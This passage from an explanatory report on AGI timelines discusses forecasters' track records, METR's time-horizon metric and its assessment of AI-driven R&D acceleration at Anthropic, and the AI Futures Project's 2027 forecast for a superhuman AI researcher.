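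Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, including those who greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests.

### For and against the cautious forecasters

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. In AI, the base rate is discouraging. One team in the 2022 tournament pointed out that the idea of AI was about 75 years old, and that many optimistic predictions in that time had overlooked obstacles. The same caution would have helped with other technologies, such as green hydrogen. Superforecasters predicted that it would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Their four big misses on AI probably share a cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of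 language models, so they shouldn't count as four separate failures of judgement.

Caution also helps forecasters avoid following fashion. The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months around ChatGPT's release. Forecasters who revise their dates that much after every famous product will often have to reverse the change.

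Critics reply that the superforecasters chose the wrong base rate. "Nothing much will change" and "the trend will continue" are both simple rules, and in the tournament both did better than the typical individual forecaster. In a field that is improving quickly, the two rules lead to very different forecasts, and choosing between them takes some knowledge of the field. Even people who follow AI closely find this hard. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% may be improving as fast as one that goes from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of two more points next time will be far too low.

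The other complaint is that cautious forecasters change their minds late. The superforecasters on LEAP raised their estimate of AI's impact by twice as much as the experts did and still ended up below them, which looks like catching up. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and doubted that they could produce new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), he withdrew that doubt after models solved important open problems in mathematics, and he now thinks they are close to the best humans.

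De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but independent results support the same conclusion. In a Metaculus contest in the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the humans had won by 20 points. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them, though it sells superforecasters' services.

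Correcting the panel's 2050 date for past errors would probably move it earlier, but the track record doesn't show by how much. LEAP's definition requires more than passing tests, and the institute found no link between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risk. The next batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030, including the one on whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The AI experts gave that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did.

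## METR's measurements of the pace of AI progress

A forecast of strong AGI depends on how fast AI is improving, and the panels in the previous section mostly underestimated that pace. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tries to measure it directly. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In November 2026, METR also estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to, and how much of the speed-up comes from AI itself.

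### The time horizon

Most AI tests stay useful for only a year or two. Once models go from failing nearly every question to passing nearly every one, a harder test replaces the old one, and nobody can compare scores between the old test and the new. In 2025 METR addressed this problem by using human working time as a common scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed skilled people on the tasks and rated tasks that took them longer as harder.

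An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a smooth curve to its successes and failures. The model's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the formula gives 80%.

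Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These times are how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. With those two numbers, the formula gives the model about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

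Until 2024 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and since then about every four. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

Going from Opus 4.5's time horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes a little over five doublings. AI would get there in late 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the summer of 2027 if each takes four.

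### Why the time horizon is wearing out

METR may not be able to tell when that happens, because it is running out of hard tasks. Its original set had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and an update in January 2026 raised that to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's uncertainty range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the longest task in the set, and a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. The best models reached that stage in 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D) are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to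 pay experts for weeks to time each one.

The tasks are also unusually easy to check. METR concentrates on software because a program either works or doesn't, and because the AI can check its own work as it goes. Messier tasks, such as running a shop or settling a dispute between departments, rarely have either advantage, so a model with a month-long horizon on software could still manage a shop poorly.

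The people METR timed were also not always comparable to experienced employees, because many were seeing the code for the first time. In its original 2025 paper, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a codebase as the people who maintained it. An AI would have to replace the maintainer, who might therefore need less than an hour for a task that takes a newcomer five hours.

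Reliability also matters, because the chance of failure grows with each task in a job. If a job consists of ten tasks in a row and nobody can correct mistakes, a worker who succeeds at each task half the time will finish the job about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per task, that rises to about one in nine. Real projects allow corrections, but only if someone notices the errors.

Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that readers were wrong to take METR's trend as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. The objection still holds for the level of the time horizon, which is weak evidence of how close AI is to doing a whole job. The trend's acceleration is better evidence, because METR's tasks were just as tidy, and its human testers just as new to the code, when progress was slower.

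### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually test AI models only after a company releases them, but companies use stronger ones internally. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's unpublished data to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and whether AI was the reason. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

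The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal surveys, headcounts, counts of merged code, test scores for unreleased models, and figures on the computing power used to train models.

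METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains. The index combines many benchmarks on a single scale and adjusts for their difficulty, so METR could compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. METR found that scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. This assumes that a point gained by a strong model represents as much progress as a point gained by a weak one, which nobody can check directly.

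The result depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. Three of the models were unreleased and finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic document, which did not include the newest models, gave a speed-up of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
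| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The last row also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. The row covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a clear test of success, and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff disagreed, but most of those on the project settled on an estimate of about two.

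The figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one, if AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had passed that factor, and that METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed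 the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a stock market filing that it has crossed its line, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.24 to 2.6 for AI alone. METR stresses that the 80% is also very uncertain, so the true range is wider.

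METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think these factors could explain why it has lasted. The timing also suggests that AI was a cause, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours.

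People still run the research at Anthropic, whose staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, for instance by testing ten ideas that a researcher would not have had time to try. Rodriguez adds that the share of research work Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none early in the year to about a quarter by August. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic is therefore far from having a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would have to replace the whole research staff.

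METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas for algorithms. It found no major obstacle, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it received more information. Ege Erdil forecasts a later date for full automation partly because he thinks computing power will limit research.

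### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks and of Anthropic's own forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

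That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it keeps outsiders from checking one of the two main conclusions, the 80%, because METR's reasoning for it is mostly missing. They can compare the other, the 1.9, with the public scores of released models. They also can't tell whether METR overlooked a bottleneck, which matters most for what happens next.

METR disclosed some other reasons for caution. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also needs companies to grant it access again, so it has a reason to soften any criticism of redactions.

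However, METR said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in public, even though METR's staff had not expected to find much of one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had not expected much either. He had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and now says he was seriously wrong. These conclusions are somewhat more believable because they contradict what METR's staff and Greenblatt expected, although Greenblatt was partly relying on METR's judgement about evidence he had not seen.

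The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the 1.9 figure. Claude Mythos, one of the models that make the recent trend line so steep, came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding on training compute counts against his explanation, but with so few models on the line, one unusual model could still distort it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish.

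The comparison with other developers' models also gives 1.4. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's older scores may have been unusually low, so that part of its recent progress was catching up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. The published evidence makes a real acceleration at Anthropic likely, but a reader who disregards the unpublished evidence could reasonably estimate it as closer to 1.4 than to 2.

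### Do researchers work twelve times faster?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people had answered quickly and a company does not move 12 times faster just because each employee does.

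METR has reason to distrust such reports. In a trial from February to June 2025, it gave experienced open-source programmers real tasks on projects they knew well and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

The AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, and METR has not managed to repeat the measurement. It began a larger trial in August 2025, but in February 2026 *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the data were unreliable. More and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do any work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150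 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure time per task properly when people ran several AI agents at once. The earlier slowdown is therefore weak evidence about AI tools in late 2026, but it does show how badly people can misjudge their own speed. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, and for its small sample and coarse questions.

Counting finished work avoids the problem of self-reports but can overstate the gain from AI. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, which all implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or people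 now merge code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, the true gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's headline figure instead. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument is that AI must speed up researchers far more than it speeds up overall progress:

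1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better software. Since compute is growing no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much work.
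3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace after several months of this, researchers now need an uplift of perhaps tenfold.

Ten is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But it is only modest support, because the 12 comes from a quick poll and the 10 from a chain of rough assumptions. The chain is also sensitive to its starting point. If Ord is right that progress is 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps require only about three times as much work, instead of 4 to 9 times.

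Cotra's argument explains how large individual gains and a modest overall speed-up can both be real. A researcher who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for experiments to run. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. If that were its only help, and supervising it took no time, researchers would get through their work only about a third faster. Any larger gain has to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead.

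### Evidence from outside Anthropic

METR studied one company, so its result may not hold for the rest of the industry. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a general acceleration using four measures of what models can do. Progress on three of them had sped up around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The fourth, which Epoch AI built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, rose in a straight line throughout. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on WeirdML, so Epoch AI suggests that recent training, which has focused on other kinds of work, may not have helped much there.

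The acceleration that Epoch found began before the one at Anthropic, and METR's baseline period already included much of the shift to reasoning models. METR's doubling is therefore probably not the same acceleration that Epoch found. But WeirdML shows that progress can speed up on the tasks developers train for and stay steady elsewhere, and AECI consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers.

OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. The target suggests that AI is not yet doing a researcher's whole job at OpenAI either, but it reflects the company's hopes and doesn't measure how much faster its models are improving.

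Benchmarks can also miss progress. Rodriguez reports that AI's progress on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even as AI solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR similarly says its own estimate could be too low because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

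## The AI Futures Project's forecast of automated AI research in 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast of automated AI research forward by roughly one to three years. Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace a company's whole research staff, would probably arrive during 2027. They gave TED-AI, their version of strong AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development.

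### The forecasters and an earlier kind of model

Three people worked full-time on *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, according to *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview. Daniel Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Thomas Larsen did much of the late drafting, and Eli Lifland specialised in forecasting dates and takeoff. Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Brendan Halstead has since become a co-author of the group's forecasts.

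The group picked 2027 before it did most of the modelling. When Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, which he based largely on intuition. Kokotajlo thought that models were already very good at most things except long, multi-step tasks, and that companies mainly had to train them for those. His median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, but shifting the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. Lifland says the published forecasts of dates mostly explained the group's reasoning and did not determine the plot.

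Older forecasts compared computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on how many operations a second the brain performs, and later changed the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a brain-like system, not just run one. Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and got a median of 2050 for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was about right on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%. Over five years, training becomes about 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra had warned at the time that very little research went into the estimate for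 algorithms.

The researcher Tom Davidson later added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and got 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project kept much of this approach but doesn't use the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI will need, because it thinks trends in what AI can do are now better evidence.

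### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project published its current model, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. It simulates the leading AI company and centers on effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Astral Codex Ten quotes estimates from Epoch AI that training runs use 3.6 times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, so effective compute grows almost 11-fold a year. The *AI Futures Model* assumes that AI's abilities rise with effective compute. To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster therefore estimates how much effective compute the milestone needs and when a company will have it.

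The AI Futures Project has three ways of forecasting when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, meaning a coding AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers. The original method extrapolates METR's time horizon to the length of task that an AC would have to handle. Nobody knows what that length is. In April 2026, the group reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate from three years of human work to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Assuming that doublings do not get easier moved the AC's arrival back five years, to 2034, in Kokotajlo's version of the model with his December 2025 inputs.

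Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The uplift an AC would provide is easier to estimate than the length of the tasks it could do, though uplift is harder to measure. The other method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index, which takes about a year at the current pace. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an AC, then use the trend to infer the capability level. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers, so the trend could change for reasons unrelated to capability.

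Each forecaster weights the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three and took this as some reason for confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because he chose most of the inputs by judgement. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but it admits that existing views may have influenced them.

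Once AI has taken over the coding, progress depends heavily on research taste. An AC could write code for a thousand experiments in a day, but the company might have enough chips to run only fifty. The group measures taste by how much a researcher gains from each experiment. In August, Lifland estimated that a company's best researcher gains about four times as much per experiment as its median researcher. In the model, AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and a SAR arrives when AI's taste matches the best human's. The group based the speed of improvement mainly on how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to top human performance in other skills. Halstead has also pointed to preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on problems with checkable answers.

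The forecasting model describes a feedback loop. AI helps a company get more from its researchers and chips, and the resulting discoveries make its software more efficient. The company uses that software to train a new AI model, which takes over more of the work. The loop slows as ideas get harder to find and a shortage of chips delays experiments. In August the group updated the forecasting model to include the time needed to train a new AI model before software improvements become useful, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

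The computer runs this loop many times, drawing each input from a range, and the results give a probability for each date. Some inputs come from data, and the group describes the others as intuitive guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the output. In December 2025, Lifland moved the AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model or a shortage of good training data.

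### Working out a date by hand

The August update includes a much simpler model with only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the calculation uses the amount above 1 and assumes that it keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months until AC = d × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, d is the number of months uplift minus 1 takes to double, and A is the uplift an AC would give. Kokotajlo's best guesses were u = 2, d = 5 and A = 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC would arrive in about May 2028.

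The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs, keeping the uplift of an AC at 20.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 2.7 | mid-2027 |

The 1.04 is the low end of what METR found in its second trial of programmers. That trial probably understated the gain, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a lower bound. The 4 is the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Disagreement about how much AI speeds up programmers today can therefore move the date from autumn 2027 to spring 2030, even if all other assumptions stay the same. The uplift of an AC matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the typical value in the full model, delays the date by less than four months.

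The doubling time also depends on reports from Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, had arrived ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt had made slower estimates.

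Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo replies that a constant bias would not change the growth rate. If people always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles as often as the true one. But this argument is weak when the first figure is as small as 1.25. If Anthropic's staff at first misjudged their speed as badly as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, there was no real gain to double, and the doubling time cannot be estimated from the survey. The later reports of much larger gains are harder to dismiss, though they could still be several times too high.

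### How the dates have moved

The table shows the median forecasts of the two people with the longest records. Milestones vary by row, so only dates for the same milestone show how much a person's forecast changed.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the date or the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | Benchmark trends and the first model, with extra time for what it might miss |
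| December 2025 – January 2026 | TED-AI | end of 2030 | start of 2035 | The new model gave AI less credit for speeding up research early on |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | mid-2032 | Same model |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | The group added uplift and revenue, and improved the model |
| August 2026 | SAR | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 | Same update |
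| 10 November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's findings on Anthropic |

Halstead's first AC median, published in August, was January 2029. Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's to January 2050 and Lifland's to October 2070. The three forecasters had similar views of how soon an AC could arrive and differed mainly on how long it might take if something went wrong.

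In 2025 the group moved its forecast to later dates, mostly because it found faults in its own work. With Lifland's inputs, the old model had put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an AC, in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored that software gets harder to improve, and it had a bug that exaggerated AI's early help. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and revised estimates, mainly of the time horizon. METR's November findings cast some doubt on the two-year correction, because they suggest that AI was already speeding up research a good deal before it could do all the coding.

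According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to about 2030 by November 2020, when he was forecasting a "point of no return" instead of AGI itself. It has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 ever since. Lifland's forecast has changed much more since then, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022 and 2038 in early 2024. In 2021 he assumed that people who work on AI tend to expect AGI too soon, but he later found that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on mathematics and general knowledge tests.

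Kokotajlo's forecast moved three years later and then three years earlier within about a year, but he had said in December 2025 what would bring his dates forward. His conditions included continued fast growth in time horizons and AI revenue that at least quadrupled in 2026. By April, time horizons were still growing fast, and Anthropic's revenue was still on a trend of growing tenfold a year. He had also thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, though it has not come so far. He expected it because companies had recently put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, and he thought they would run out of room to keep increasing it so quickly.

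### Comparing *AI 2027* with events

The group also makes forecasts by comparing real-world measures, such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, with its scenario's figures for the same date. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the scenario's takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, an AC would arrive in mid-2027.

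The single percentage combines very different results. Second Thoughts objects that in the February grading, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The overall 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of how useful AI is in practice. The forecasters reply that the leading companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, has since passed it. They also say that the uplift score was low partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

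Several of the scenario's political predictions have failed so far. By August, China had not merged its AI companies' projects, and AI was much less prominent in public opinion than the scenario predicted. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between Chinese and American models. It had the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American company's, and by one index the gap was about four months.

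In November the group calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. On the measure closest to automated research, then, actual progress had gone from far behind the scenario in February to ahead of it. Some of this change must be real, given how much the models improved. But the February and November figures rest on different kinds of estimate, and nobody measured the speedup the same way both times.

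### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project started from METR's best guesses, which imply that AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
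| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's own estimates of their uplift | mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

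The straight-line method gives two dates because one version allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The two dates for the capability index depend on whether AI was already speeding up research a year ago. Three of the simple methods, based on taste, Anthropic's task figures and staff estimates, leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could easily be too late. Davidson's model, by contrast, gives superintelligence in about a year only by assuming that software can keep improving itself at an accelerating rate without more chips, which many sceptics dispute.

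The group got its earliest date, February 2027, by running the AI Futures Model many times, keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looking at when a SAR arrived in those runs. In the typical run it kept, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September. February 2027 is hard to believe, given how little METR found AI could yet contribute on its own to the most important parts of model training. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because AI's influence was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs it had kept.

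The filter also left very little of the model's forecast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Such a surprise should make a forecaster doubt the model, the measurement or both. Suppose the chance was 4%, and that METR would report a speed-up of this size in 80% of the cases where it was real and 10% of the cases where it was not (both rates are invented). Out of 1,000 cases, METR would report 32 of the 40 real speed-ups and 96 that were not real, so only a quarter of its reports would be right.

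The forecasters can reasonably answer that the 4% came from a model with known gaps, and that METR's finding is a good reason to stop believing that figure. But the same gaps make the filtered dates less trustworthy. The group has looked for what went wrong and says its analysis is too preliminary for strong conclusions. The simple methods support its case better because they don't depend on the full model being right.

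Those methods are weak in a different way, because most of them use evidence from one company, some of it secret. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the true share is 50%, AI alone would have made progress 1.45 times as fast as before, instead of 1.7 times. If Toby Ord is right that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of that increase, the figure falls to about 1.3. Either figure would be much closer to what the model predicted and would justify a smaller change in the dates. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Even Cotra, who finds the acceleration dramatic, agrees that the debate needs far more and better concrete evidence.

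Evidence from other companies is less favourable to the forecast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses workplace data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than it does on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. This is a strong objection to dating automated research from the time horizon alone, since a SAR would have to do the messy parts of the job too. It is weaker against the November forecast, which relies mainly on how fast models are improving and how much AI contributes to that. AI can speed up a laboratory while failing at many of its longer tasks if people do those tasks instead, though a company that still needs people for them does not have a SAR.

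Together, the methods support a substantial chance of a SAR in 2027. The claim that one is more likely than not depends much more heavily on METR's estimate being close to right and on the last parts of a researcher's job being no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

### Christiano's and Mowshowitz's forecasts

Paul Christiano made a similar forecast in the same month, giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made modern chatbots practical, and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking only for himself.

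Christiano gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance by November 2027. Superintelligence is a harder milestone than TED-AI, so he must give TED-AI at least the same chance, which is close to the group's 35–65% and may be within it. The AI Futures Project lists his earlier essay *Takeoff speeds* among the main arguments for a slow takeoff, so he has not always predicted a sudden one.

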